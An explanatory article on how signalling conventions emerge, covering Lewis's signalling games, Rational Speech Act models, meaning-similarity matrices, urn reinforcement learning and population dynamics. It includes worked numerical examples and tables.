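# How Signalling Conventions Emerge in Rational Speech Act Models and in Signalling Games with Similar Meanings

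## What are signalling games, Rational Speech Act models and similarity between meanings?

A signalling convention is a shared way of using signals that works because others follow it, though a different way could have worked just as well. English speakers say "dog" and Spanish speakers say "perro", and neither word suits the animal better. Researchers study such conventions with two kinds of mathematical model. Signalling games come from game theory, the study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what other people decide. In these games, a sender and a receiver, who may start with no common language, have to coordinate on what signals mean. Rational Speech Act (RSA) models come from linguistics and cognitive science. They describe a speaker and a listener who already share a vocabulary and reason about each other to communicate more than a word's literal meaning.

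The simplest signalling games and Rational Speech Act models treat every misunderstanding as equally bad. But many things people talk about, such as colours, can be more or less similar, so some misunderstandings are worse than others. A listener who pictures a slightly different blue from the one the speaker meant has mostly understood.

### Lewis's signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), began with coordination problems, in which each person's best action depends on what the others do and more than one combination of actions would suit everybody. In his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, local telephone calls used to cut off without warning after three minutes. To reconnect, one party had to ring while the other waited. Residents settled on the rule that the original caller rings back, though the opposite rule would have worked almost as well. Following either rule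 is an equilibrium, a combination of actions in which nobody could do better by acting differently alone.

Signalling is a coordination problem in which one person has information and sends a signal to another, who acts on it. Lepore and Stone's *David Lewis on Convention* retells the standard example, from Longfellow's poem about the American Revolution. The sexton of a Boston church can see whether British troops are coming by land or by sea. Paul Revere, who must organise the defence, can see only the lanterns in the belfry. If the sexton hangs one lantern for land and two for sea, and Revere reads them that way, the defence is always in the right place. The reverse code works just as well, but signalling fails if the sexton uses one code and Revere reads the other.

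*Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms, 2008) describes the general signalling game. Chance determines the meaning (called a "state" in the older literature). The sender sees it and sends a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Exactly one act is right for each meaning, and both players get 1 if the receiver chooses it and 0 if not. The signals initially have no meaning. A sender's strategy assigns a signal to every meaning, and a receiver's strategy assigns an act to every signal.

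With two meanings, two signals and two acts, each player has four strategies. If the meanings are equally likely, the average payoff for each pair of strategies is as follows.

| Sender's strategy | Receiver: a→1, b→2 | Receiver: a→2, b→1 | Receiver: always 1 | Receiver: always 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1→a, 2→b | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| 1→b, 2→a | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| always a | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| always b | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

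The two cells with a payoff of 1 are what Lewis called signalling systems, in which every meaning has its own signal and the receiver always understands it. If either player alone switches to a different strategy, that player's payoff falls.

The four cells at the bottom right are also equilibria. The sender uses one signal for every meaning and the receiver ignores it. This is called total pooling. The signal carries no information, but neither player can fix this alone. The sender gains nothing by distinguishing the meanings while the receiver ignores the signal, and the receiver gains nothing by attending to a signal that never changes. Pooling does less harm when one meaning is common. If meaning 2 comes up nine times in ten, a receiver who always does act 2 is right 90 per cent of the time.

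Partial pooling needs at least three meanings. In an example from Skyrms, the sender uses signal 3 for meaning 1 and signal 1 for both meanings 2 and 3, and never sends signal 2. The receiver answers signal 3 with act 1 and any other signal with act 3. If the meanings are equally likely, they succeed two-thirds of the time. Signal 2 could distinguish meaning 2 from meaning 3, but the sender has no reason to use it, because the receiver would still answer with act 3. The receiver has no reason to change its response to signal 2, because the sender never sends it. The example doesn't show whether agents who learn by trial and error would stop using such a pattern.

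Lewis's game isolates one question, how an arbitrary token can come to stand for something, and leaves out most of language. Lepore and Stone point out that one lantern means "the British are coming by land" and "prepare the land defences" equally, and nothing in the game separates the report from the order. In *Models of symbol emergence in communication*, Zubek, Korbak and Raczaszek-Leonardi (2023) use the game as a template for comparing simulations in fields from philosophy to robotics, but they object that a natural language, with its syntax and its talk of abstract things, is much more than a mapping from signals to objects.

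### What Lewis meant by a convention

An old puzzle stood in the way of calling language conventional. If conventions are agreements, people would have needed a language in which to make the first one. Lewis's answer was a definition that mentions no agreement. In its fuller form, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives it, a regularity R in how a population behaves in some recurring situation is a convention when:

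1. all members follow R;
2. each expects the rest to follow it;
3. their preferences over the possible combinations of actions are roughly the same;
4. each wants everyone to follow R, so long as no more than one person fails to;
5. each would likewise want everyone to follow some rival regularity R′, incompatible with R, if all or all but one followed that instead.

These facts must also be common knowledge: everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

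The fourth clause requires more than an equilibrium. Lewis imagines party guests who want to dress like the majority but would also enjoy sneering at a badly dressed minority. If they all dress alike, no one regrets his own choice, but some wish that others had chosen differently, so Lewis does not count their uniformity as a convention. The fifth clause captures arbitrariness. Precedent takes the place of agreement. People who have coordinated in one way before expect to do so again, and this expectation gives them a reason to conform. Their conformity then sets the next precedent.

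*Convention for One* (2026) describes this account as still arguably the received view in philosophy, though critics have disputed nearly every clause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Tyler Burge's case of an isolated people whose religion teaches that theirs is the only possible language. They know of no alternative, so their language does not meet Lewis's definition of a convention, yet their words seem as conventional as anyone's. *Convention for One* disputes the assumption that a convention needs a group. In its example, a woman wakes at night and cannot remember whether she has taken her pill, so she starts tipping the bottle over after taking it. She is the sender in a signalling game with two meanings, and her later self is the receiver.

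Common knowledge is the condition that modellers most readily drop. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* recounts that Lewis had sender and receiver choose their strategies rationally, whereas Skyrms let natural selection or simple learning shape them. Skyrms's change lets the game describe many more creatures and machines, but it means using the word "convention" more loosely than Lewis did. Honeybees signal with a waggle dance, but Lepore and Stone note that Lewis's definition does not seem to cover hard-wired behaviour, since the bees could not have followed another rule. In the looser sense common in simulations, agents have a convention if their behaviour is stable, shared and could have settled differently.

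### The Rational Speech Act model

Pragmatics is the study of what speakers convey beyond the literal meaning of their words. *Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the Rational Speech Act (RSA) framework as the most prominent formal account of pragmatics in the probabilistic tradition. The framework began with Frank and Goodman's *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012), which used a reference game where a speaker describes one of several visible objects with a single word and a listener has to pick it out.

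The model starts from a lexicon, a table of how well each word *w* fits each meaning *m*. In the simplest case the entries are 1 for true and 0 for false. Three rules then build on one another. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so the probabilities come from computing the right-hand side for every option and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

The literal listener takes the word at face value, combining the lexicon with the prior P(m), the probability of each meaning before anyone speaks:

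L₀(m|w) ∝ lexicon(w, m) · P(m)

The pragmatic speaker prefers words that would lead this literal listener to the right meaning, less whatever effort the word costs:

S(w|m) ∝ exp(α · U(w, m)), where U(w, m) = log L₀(m|w) − cost(w)

The pragmatic listener works backwards from the word to the meanings that would have made such a speaker choose it:

L₁(m|w) ∝ S(w|m) · P(m)

The rationality parameter α sets how strongly the speaker prefers the more useful word. When α = 1 and all words have equal costs, the exponential and the logarithm cancel, and the speaker chooses words in proportion to the literal listener's chance of getting the meaning right. As α grows, the speaker comes closer to always choosing the most useful word.

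*A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) works through an example with three equally likely objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker can use "blue", "green", "square" or "circle", which are all equally easy to say, and α is 1. Suppose the speaker says "blue".

| | Blue square | Blue circle | Green square |
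|---|---|---|---|
| Literal listener's belief after "blue" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Speaker's probability of saying "blue" for this object | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Pragmatic listener's belief after "blue" | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

The speaker's probabilities in the middle row depend on the other words available. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" each give the literal listener an even chance of choosing correctly, so the speaker uses them equally often. For the blue circle, "circle" always succeeds and "blue" succeeds half the time, so the speaker says "circle" with probability two thirds and "blue" with probability one third. On hearing "blue", the pragmatic listener compares 0.5 with 0.33 and rescales them to 0.6 for the square and 0.4 for the circle. The square is more likely because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle".

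This answer depends on both α and the prior. At α = 2, the pragmatic listener's belief in the blue square rises to 0.71. At α = 1, if the pragmatic listener starts out thinking that the blue circle is more than one and a half times as likely a topic as the blue square, the circle remains more probable even though the reasoning about the speaker counts against it.

The same arithmetic applies to a classic case in linguistics, the inference from "some" to "not all". Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, considers a speaker describing how many of four cookies Alex ate. "Some" is literally true of one, two, three or four, so a literal listener who hears it gives four a probability of 0.25. A speaker who knows that Alex ate all four says "all" with probability 0.8 and "some" with probability 0.2. A pragmatic listener who hears "some" therefore lowers the probability of four to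 about 0.06. The model treats the implication as a matter of degree, whereas older accounts treated it as either present or absent.

Frank and Goodman tested the model on 745 people online, who divided bets among the possible answers. One group bet on which word a speaker would use for an object, and another on which object a speaker meant by a word. A third group bet on the object without knowing the word, and their bets supplied the prior. The model's predictions correlated with average bets at 0.98 for speakers and 0.99 for listeners. The listener correlation is slightly inflated because it includes cases where the word alone determines the answer. Without predictions of 0 and 100, it falls to 0.87, which is still high. All the participants already knew what "blue" and "circle" mean, so the experiment did not test how words acquire such meanings.

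That is true of the framework as well as the experiment. In deriving their model, Frank and Goodman state that speaker and listener share both the vocabulary and the meaning of each word. In *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, Goodman and Frank (2016) explain that the literal listener stops an infinite regress of reasoning and brings conventional meaning into the calculation. Degen describes language use in RSA as an instance of Lewis's signalling game. The two are similar, but a signalling game must explain where meanings come from, while a standard RSA model starts with a shared lexicon and explains what people do with it. If every word fitted every object equally well, and all words had the same cost, the three rules would return only the prior.

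Some extensions of the standard RSA model leave the listener unsure what particular words mean and let that uncertainty shrink during conversation. According to *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (2025), analysing a signalling game means finding strategies in equilibrium, while RSA describes a sequence of probabilistic updates by a speaker who tends to choose the best word but doesn't always do so.

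### Similarity between meanings

In Lewis's game a wrong act pays 0, however close it came. Carlsson and Dubhashi (2023), in *Pragmatic Reasoning in Structured Signaling Games*, add a similarity matrix Z to the game. Its entry for two meanings is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how alike they are, with ones on the diagonal because every meaning is fully similar to itself. Given any measure *d* of how far apart two meanings lie, one can construct such a matrix as

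Z = exp(−βd), with β > 0

Similarity falls quickly with distance when β is large, and in the limit only an exact match counts, as in the classical game. A β close to 0 makes all meanings nearly interchangeable.

For colours, Carlsson and Dubhashi take their similarity formula, exp(−β*d*), from earlier work on colour naming. Here *d* is the squared distance in CIELAB, a coordinate system for colour perception, and β is 0.001. Suppose a light blue and a dark blue lie 15 units apart, and both lie 80 units from a red. The two blues then have a similarity of exp(−0.225), or about 0.80, while each blue has a similarity to the red of exp(−6.4), or about 0.002. Someone who asks for dark blue paint could use light blue instead, but not red.

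The difference matters when there are fewer words than colours. Suppose the three colours are equally likely and the sender has only two words. If the payoff is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, a vocabulary with one word for both blues has an average payoff of 0.67, and so does a vocabulary with one word for dark blue and red. If the payoff equals the similarity between the colour the sender meant and the colour the receiver picks, the first vocabulary averages 0.93 and the second still averages 0.67. An RSA model can instead include similarity in the speaker's utility, giving partial credit when the listener's guess is close to the intended meaning.

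Carlsson and Dubhashi use the term "signalling game" differently from Lewis, which can be misleading. Their agents share both a lexicon and a similarity matrix, while Lewis's players have no shared lexicon. The lexicon and the similarity matrix are independent, since agents with similar eyes may agree on which colours look alike long before they agree on what to call them.

A similarity matrix doesn't determine a vocabulary either, since swapping the words for "blue" and "red" throughout a community leaves everyone's payoff the same. But the matrix does make a vocabulary that groups dark blue with red worse than one that groups the blues together, so the groupings are less arbitrary than the labels. Several philosophers have argued that arbitrariness comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Mandy Simons and Kevin Zollman, who tie it to how likely a solution is to emerge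 and persist, and Cailin O'Connor, who applies a measure of this kind to colour words. On that view, the sounds of a colour vocabulary can be almost wholly conventional while its boundaries are much less so.

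## How do agents with no shared language settle on one by trial and error?

Lewis's players arrive at a convention by reasoning about what others will do. According to *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011), Skyrms asked instead for the simplest mechanism that ensures a signalling system emerges. In most answers, either individuals repeat what has worked for them before or successful strategies spread through a population. The basic results come from games like Lewis's, in which all mistakes are equally bad.

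### Learning with urns

In the standard model of individual learning, Roth–Erev reinforcement, an agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to the total reward that action has earned so far. This works like drawing balls from urns. The sender has an urn for each meaning, holding balls marked with signals. The receiver has an urn for each signal, holding balls marked with acts. Every urn starts with one ball of each kind. A round has four steps:

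1. Chance picks a meaning.
2. The sender draws a ball from the urn for that meaning and sends the signal marked on it.
3. The receiver draws a ball from the urn for that signal and does the act marked on it.
4. Both put their balls back. If the act matches the meaning, each player also adds one more ball of the same kind to the urn it came from. After a failure the urns stay as they were.

Here is how four rounds might go with two equally likely meanings, 1 and 2, and two signals, a and b.

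| Round | Meaning → signal → act | Sender's urn for 1 (a : b) | Sender's urn for 2 (a : b) | Receiver's urn for a (act 1 : act 2) | Receiver's urn for b (act 1 : act 2) | Chance of success in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 → a → 2, success | 1 : 1 | 2 : 1 | 1 : 2 | 1 : 1 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 1 → a → 2, failure | 1 : 1 | 2 : 1 | 1 : 2 | 1 : 1 | 0.51 |
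| 3 | 1 → b → 1, success | 1 : 2 | 2 : 1 | 1 : 2 | 2 : 1 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 2 → a → 2, success | 1 : 2 | 3 : 1 | 1 : 3 | 2 : 1 | 0.59 |

The success in round 1 is luck, but it changes the odds for both meanings. After signal a, the receiver is now more likely to choose act 2 than act 1. Signal a therefore works for meaning 1 only a third of the time, while signal b still works half the time. This makes b more likely to earn a reward for meaning 1, and each such reward makes the next one more likely.

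In *Learning to signal* (2009), Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues proved that this process succeeds. With probability 1, the players' success rate tends to 1 as the number of rounds grows, and each of the two codes is equally likely to win. The proof follows the quantity

Q = x(1,a) · x(2,b) − x(1,b) · x(2,a)

where x(1,a) is the share of all the sender's balls that lie in the urn for meaning 1 and carry signal a, and so on. Q is zero when the sender uses the signals in the same proportions for both meanings, so that they carry no information. After the four rounds above, Q is about −0.10. Argiento and colleagues showed that on average Q rises when it is positive and falls when it is negative, so a slight lean towards either code tends to grow.

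The theorem concerns the limit of infinitely many rounds, but simulated players usually get close to a signalling system much sooner. In *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, Barrett (2006) ran 1,000 pairs of urn learners for a million rounds each. Their success rates were typically above 0.999, and only three pairs were still below 0.8. Those three also approached a signalling system later.

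### More than two meanings

The same learners often fail when the game is slightly larger. In Barrett's simulations with equally likely meanings and as many signals as meanings, 9.6 per cent of runs failed with three meanings, 21.9 per cent with four and 59.4 per cent with eight. Barrett says a run fails if its success rate is below 0.8, but the detailed results for eight meanings show that the 59.4 per cent includes every run below 0.875. More practice helps little. With four meanings, the failure rate was 23 per cent after 100,000 rounds and still 19 per cent after 100 million.

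In one failed run with meanings A, B and C, the sender used signals 0 and 2 for A, and signal 1 for both B and C. The receiver answered signal 1 with act B 62 per cent of the time and with act C otherwise. The players therefore succeeded every time with A, 62 per cent of the time with B and 38 per cent with C, for an average of two-thirds. Signal 2 could have distinguished C from B, but the receiver's urn for it held 146,829 balls for act A and one for act C. The receiver also had no reason to change, since the sender used signal 2 only for A.

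Hu and colleagues proved that such outcomes can persist however long the simulation runs. For any number of equally likely meanings and any number of signals, the players' expected payoff rises on average and converges. But the process has a positive probability of settling on any pattern in which every meaning and every signal is in use and, if a meaning has several signals, none of them is used for another meaning. Such a pattern can waste signals on one meaning while other meanings have to share. This cannot happen with two meanings and two signals, because giving both signals to one meaning would leave the other with none of its own.

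Their theorem also contradicts Barrett's conjecture that no run with at least as many signals as meanings would ever approach a success rate below one half. None had done so in Barrett's simulations. With eight meanings, however, the theorem allows players to end up with seven signals for one meaning and a single signal for the other seven, which gives a success rate of one quarter. This must be very rare, since none of Barrett's 1,000 runs with eight meanings fell below one half.

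Spare signals make failure less likely. In runs with three meanings, Barrett found a failure rate of 12 per cent with three signals, 1.5 per cent with four and zero with five. However, the languages that emerge with spare signals contain synonyms.

### Strategies that spread through a population

The replicator dynamics describe a population so large that chance events average out. If xᵢ is the share of senders who use strategy i, then

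dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ · (payoff of strategy i − average payoff of senders)

and receivers follow an equation of the same form. Suppose that 60 per cent of senders use one signalling code and 40 per cent use the reverse, and that receivers divide in the same way. Senders with the majority code succeed 60 per cent of the time and the others 40 per cent, while the average is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The majority code spreads because it does better than average, and as it spreads its advantage grows.

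Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues (2014) review the mathematical results in *Some dynamics of signaling games*. With two equally likely meanings, almost every starting population ends in a signalling system. Huttegger proved in 2007 that this does not hold in general. With more meanings, or two meanings of unequal probability, whole regions of starting populations end in a less successful state. Pawlowitsch (2008), in *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal signaling system*, independently reached the same conclusion by working out which strategies are neutrally stable, meaning that no rare newcomer can do better against the population, though some may do equally well.

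According to Pawlowitsch (2006), an earlier version of that work, a neutrally stable language can have synonyms and ambiguous signals, but it cannot have both a signal that is never sent and a meaning that receivers never infer. This rules out Skyrms's three-meaning example, in which the sender never uses signal 2 and the receiver never does act 2. While nobody sends signal 2, receivers who would answer it with act 2 do no worse than the others, so a few of them can appear by chance. Senders who use signal 2 for meaning 2 then do better than other senders, and the pattern breaks down. Barrett's failed run cannot change in this way, because the sender constantly uses the spare signal for A, and a receiver who reinterpreted it would immediately lose payoff.

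### When some meanings are more common

When one of two meanings occurs 90 per cent of the time, a receiver who ignores the signals and always does the act for the common meaning succeeds only 0.1 less often than one using a perfect language. Urn learners easily fall into this habit. At the starting odds, each round has a 0.45 chance of being a success with the common meaning and a 0.05 chance of being a success with the rare one, so each of the receiver's urns gains, on average, nine balls for the common act for every ball for the rare act. Once the receiver nearly always does the common act, the rare meaning nearly always fails whichever signal the sender uses. These failures don't weaken the habit, because they leave the urns unchanged.

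Barrett varied the probabilities in games with three meanings and three signals, with 100 runs each.

| Probabilities of the meanings | Runs that approached a signalling system | Success rate from ignoring signals | Runs that did no better than that |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 92% | 0.33 | 0% |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 69% | 0.40 | 0% |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 42% | 0.50 | 0% |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 12% | 0.60 | 8% |
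| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0% | 0.80 | 37% |

The remaining runs ended in partial pooling. Pooling becomes more common as the probabilities grow less equal, but it reduces the success rate less. In the last row, 63 per cent of runs reached a success rate of 0.9 by distinguishing the common meaning and one rare one.

### Remedies

Urn learners get stuck because the balls added after early successes are never removed. One remedy is to punish failure by removing a ball of the kind drawn (though never the last one). The right amount of punishment depends on the game. With four meanings, Barrett found that adding one ball after a success and removing one after a failure raised the share of successful runs from 78 to 99 per cent. Removing two balls after each failure instead lowered it to 76 per cent. With eight meanings, the one-for-one rule did worse than no punishment, probably because beginners fail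 seven times out of eight and rarely build up any habit. Adding two balls and removing one worked much better; 89 per cent of runs ended with a success rate above 0.875.

Another remedy is forgetting. Barrett and Zollman's *The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language* (2008) tests learners whose old rewards fade and who judge each new reward against what they have come to expect. The three meanings had probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. When the learners lost 0.1 per cent of their accumulated weights at each update, 36 per cent of runs ended with success rates below 0.93. At 1 per cent, no run ended that low, and the average success rate was 0.986. At 30 per cent, the average fell to 0.937 because the learners were also forgetting what worked. *Learning Compositional Negation in Populations of Roth-Erev and Neural Agents* (2020) describes a cruder version, in which resetting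 the accumulated rewards often helped urn learners escape poor solutions.

It is less clear whether people forget in a way that helps them settle on a language. Barrett had earlier run this type of learner with parameter values based on human experiments, and all 617 runs with three equally likely meanings had success rates above 0.99. Barrett and Zollman used the same values with a tenth as many rounds, and the average success rate was 0.82. The earlier result may depend on very long runs or on details of the program.

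Under "win-stay, lose-randomise", the rule that uses the least memory, agents keep a response that has just worked and otherwise choose again at random. Barrett and Zollman proved that such agents eventually reach a signalling system with any number of meanings, whatever their probabilities, provided there are as many signals as meanings. The randomness is essential, because agents with two meanings who always switch after a failure cycle forever unless they start with a signalling system. However, a single misheard signal can make both agents abandon a code that works.

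Random changes to the weights in the urns can also dislodge a bad convention. Barrett multiplied every weight by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 after each round, and all 100 runs approached perfect signalling in games with three, four and eight meanings. Adding noise only to the signals did not help, because it left the accumulated weights intact.

In a population with mutation, a few agents are always switching to a random strategy. Huttegger and colleagues report that with two unequally likely meanings, mutation leads almost all populations to a signalling system if senders and receivers mutate equally often. If receivers mutate much less often than senders, a state with almost no communication can remain stable. With three meanings, mutation makes at least one resting point near each family of partial pooling patterns unstable, but no general theorem guarantees that populations then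 reach a signalling system.

Shearer (2025), in *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence*, instead changes how the urns work. The sender has an urn for each signal, filled with balls marked with meanings. The sender draws from the urns in a fixed order and uses the first signal whose ball matches the current meaning, or stays silent if none matches. The receiver chooses among acts in the same way. As one meaning fills a signal's urn, that signal becomes less available for other meanings, which prevents pooling. Shearer proved that these learners reach a signalling system with probability 1 whenever there are as many signals as meanings, however likely each meaning is. Part of the gain comes from letting agents do nothing, which Lewis's game does not allow.

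### Learning by gradients

Many machine-learning systems learn by slightly shifting the probabilities of their actions to raise their expected payoff. Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026), in *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, studied such methods in a wider class of games, where sender and receiver may want different things. They focused on strict equilibria, in which any player who deviates does worse. They proved that two standard methods (online mirror descent and regularised dual averaging) converge to a strict equilibrium in which every signal is used if they start close enough to it. The region their proof covers is larger when deviating lowers a player's payoff more, relative to how quickly the players' incentives change nearby.

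Proving that the players converge from every starting point is harder. The usual proofs require that the players' incentives, added together, never point away from the equilibrium. Sahitaj and colleagues constructed a game with two meanings, two signals and two acts in which the combined incentives can point away from it. The sender prefers a particular signal for each meaning, but the players may start with a working code that uses the signals the other way round. The sender would gain a little by switching to the preferred signals, but the receiver would lose more than that by abandoning the current code first.

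Lewis's signalling systems are strict equilibria, so the local guarantee applies to them. Partial pooling is not strict, because a sender with two signals for one meaning can use either without changing its payoff. In experiments by Sahitaj and colleagues, most methods failed to converge in games whose only equilibrium was non-strict. This result doesn't show that gradient learners would escape partial pooling in Lewis's game, where a signalling system is also available. Huttegger and colleagues point out that under the replicator dynamics, populations that start close enough to a partial pooling pattern end up in one.

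### Combined signals

When there are fewer signals than meanings, agents can combine signals. Barrett simulated two senders who each had two signals, with a receiver who saw both senders' signals and had to identify one of four meanings. After a million rounds, 27 per cent of runs had failed, slightly more than with one sender and four signals. In successful runs, each pair of signals identified one meaning, and Barrett described the result as a simple grammar.

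Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, argues that the receiver in such models does not understand the parts of a message. Suppose the four meanings are a red dress, a blue dress, a red suit and a blue suit. One sender indicates the garment and the other the colour. If the second sender replaces "red" with the unfamiliar word "rouge", a receiver who understood the parts would still know that "dress, rouge" means some kind of dress. The standard receiver has a separate urn for each pair of signals and no urn for "dress" alone, so the new pair gives it no information. A full message carries two bits, and half of all messages contain the new word. The standard receiver loses an average of one bit per message, while a receiver who understood the parts would lose half a bit.

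Freeborn's simplest solution is to give the receiver one urn for each individual signal and add up the balls for each act. The receiver then strongly favours the act with the most support. If it chose in proportion to the totals instead, then after "red" and "dress" it would pick the red dress only half the time, and the red suit and the blue dress a quarter of the time each. In simulations, this receiver learned the code and lost only about half a bit when a word changed. Freeborn notes that it amounts to a very simple neural network. Other modellers have reached similar results by letting a reward for one meaning also reinforce similar meanings. Because Freeborn's receiver starts with separate urns for the two senders' signals, it already treats messages as having parts and only has to learn what the parts mean.

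## Can reasoning about each other create a convention, or only sharpen one?

Urn learners need many rounds of success and failure to settle on a code. People often understand an unfamiliar use of a word the first time they hear it, by working out why the speaker chose it. In the RSA model, such reasoning cannot replace that practice by itself, because it cannot give meaning to words that have none. The recursion must start from some difference between the words.

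### Starting from a tie

Suppose there are two equally likely meanings and two words, and in the lexicon, each word fits each meaning equally well. The literal listener learns nothing from either word, so the speaker uses both words equally often for each meaning. The pragmatic listener therefore learns nothing either, and further rounds of reasoning leave this unchanged.

Bergen, Levy and Goodman (2015), in *Pragmatic Reasoning through Semantic Inference*, proved a general version of this. If two words have the same literal meaning, RSA listeners interpret them identically at every recursion depth, even if one word takes more effort to say. The speaker uses the harder word less often, but by the same factor for every meaning, so the factor cancels out when the listener compares the meanings.

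Other models of rational agents face the same problem. In *Signaling Under Uncertainty* (2018), Brochhagen notes that a shared belief in everyone's rationality lets us predict little about a signalling game played only once. Both codes would work, and neither player has reason to expect the other to think of one first.

### What can break the tie

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people solve such problems by choosing whatever stands out, which he called a focal point. Suppose two partners win a prize if they pick the same one of four squares without communicating. If three squares are blue and one is red, most people will pick the red one, though any shared choice would win. In one of Schelling's informal tests, people tried to match a partner by naming heads or tails, and 31 out of 44 said heads. Two people drawn from that group would match about 58 per cent of the time, compared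 with 50 per cent for random guessing.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) mentions two explanations of why focal points work. In cognitive hierarchy theory, some people choose what catches their eye, others expect this and choose the same thing, and so on. In team reasoning, people ask what would be best for the pair. Both explanations work only if something in the situation stands out. Team reasoning alone can't decide between two codes that work equally well, because they are equally good for the pair.

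As LaCroix (2019) recounts in *On Salience and Signalling in Sender-Receiver Games*, Lewis used salience to explain how people agree on a convention, while Skyrms's learners don't need it. Precedent can make a code salient because it worked last time, but it can't explain the first success. An urn learner first succeeds by chance, and the balls added afterwards make the same choices more likely. An RSA speaker choosing between equally good words may also happen to be understood, but the recursion doesn't carry that success into the next exchange. For that, the agents must revise their lexicon, which takes learning over several exchanges.

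Sometimes the situation favours one reading. Misyak, Noguchi and Chater (2016), in *Instantaneous Conventions*, gave people a cooperative task with no language and only minimal signals. The participants invented conventions on the spot and changed them from trial to trial, so that the same signal successfully carried opposite messages. A fixed lexicon could not produce this, so the participants must have used what they both knew about the task to work out which reading made sense. *Exploiting individual differences to bootstrap communication* (2025) uses a model to reach a compatible conclusion, that communication can begin if agents behave predictably in a given situation and their psychological states are aligned before anyone signals.

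In RSA, the lexicon breaks the tie. Brochhagen adopts the linguist Michael Franke's suggestion that literal meaning is a focal point. It differs from Schelling's focal points, which settle a choice at the end of deliberation, because pragmatic reasoning starts from literal meaning and can then move away from it.

### Amplifying a small bias

The lexicon need not favour one code by much. Suppose word a fits meaning 1 with a value of 0.6 and meaning 2 with 0.4, while word b fits them the other way round. The meanings are equally likely and the words have equal costs. A literal listener who hears a gives meaning 1 a probability of 0.6. When the speaker means 1, the odds of saying a rather than b are

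(0.6 / 0.4)^α = 1.5^α

Because the example is symmetric, these are also the pragmatic listener's odds on meaning 1 after hearing a. The next round raises the odds to the power α again. In terms of log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), each round multiplies by α:

log-odds after n rounds = αⁿ · log 1.5

The table gives the listener's belief in meaning 1 after hearing a.

| Rounds of reasoning | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
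|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.998 |

Reasoning amplifies the bias only if α is greater than 1. When α equals 1, reasoning doesn't change the bias, and when α is below 1, it shrinks the bias toward zero. An exact tie has log-odds of zero, which stay zero for any α.

The tipping point depends on how a model defines utility. RSA uses the logarithm of the listener's probability of choosing the right meaning. Brochhagen uses the probability itself, which puts the tipping point for the same example at a rationality of 2. In Brochhagen's model of "some" and "all", with rationality set to 1, choices move towards 50–50 as the reasoning deepens.

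With enough rounds, a tiny bias is sufficient. At α = 2, a fit of 0.51 grows beyond 0.99 in seven rounds, but it reaches only 0.54 after two. Carlsson and Dubhashi cite evidence that people rarely use more than one or two levels of recursion in signalling games, so reasoning within a single exchange is unlikely to turn a very slight preference into a reliable code.

The agents also need to share the bias, because each carries out the recursion privately. Suppose the listener's lexicon leans the opposite way from the speaker's, with 0.4 where the speaker has 0.6. After four rounds at α = 2, each is almost certain of a different code, and they understand each other about 0.3 per cent of the time. Without any reasoning, they would understand each other nearly as often as if they had guessed.

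### What the recursion maximises

It seems natural to expect that speakers and listeners who keep reasoning about each other will communicate better and better, and several researchers had conjectured this from simulations. Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, proved that the recursion instead climbs the quantity

G = H(U|M) + α · E[V]

In their notation, U is the speaker's word (or utterance), M is the meaning, V is the word's utility and E[V] is the average utility. H(U|M) is the entropy of the speaker's choices once the meaning is known. It is zero if the speaker always uses the same word for the same meaning, and highest if the speaker picks words at random. Zaslavsky and colleagues interpret high entropy as low effort, because selecting words precisely takes work.

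Their proof shows that each round of RSA consists of two steps of a known algorithm, alternating maximisation:

1. Hold the listener fixed and find the speaker who makes G as large as possible. Setting the derivative of G to zero gives a speaker who chooses words in proportion to exp(α · V), which is the RSA speaker.
2. Hold the speaker fixed and find the listener who makes G as large as possible. The solution is the RSA listener.

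Neither step can lower G, and G has an upper limit, so its value converges, though possibly to a local maximum. The listener's step can only help communication, because H(U|M) depends on the speaker alone. The speaker's step may lower expected utility in exchange for more randomness.

The two-word example shows when this happens. At the end of each round, speaker and listener have the same probabilities, so E[V] equals −H(U|M) and the formula reduces to

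G = (1 − α) · H(U|M)

If α is below 1, G is highest when the speaker chooses at random. For example, at α = 0.5, G rises from 0.344 to 0.346 between the first and second rounds, while expected utility falls from −0.688 to −0.692. If α is above 1, G is highest when the entropy is zero and every meaning has its own word.

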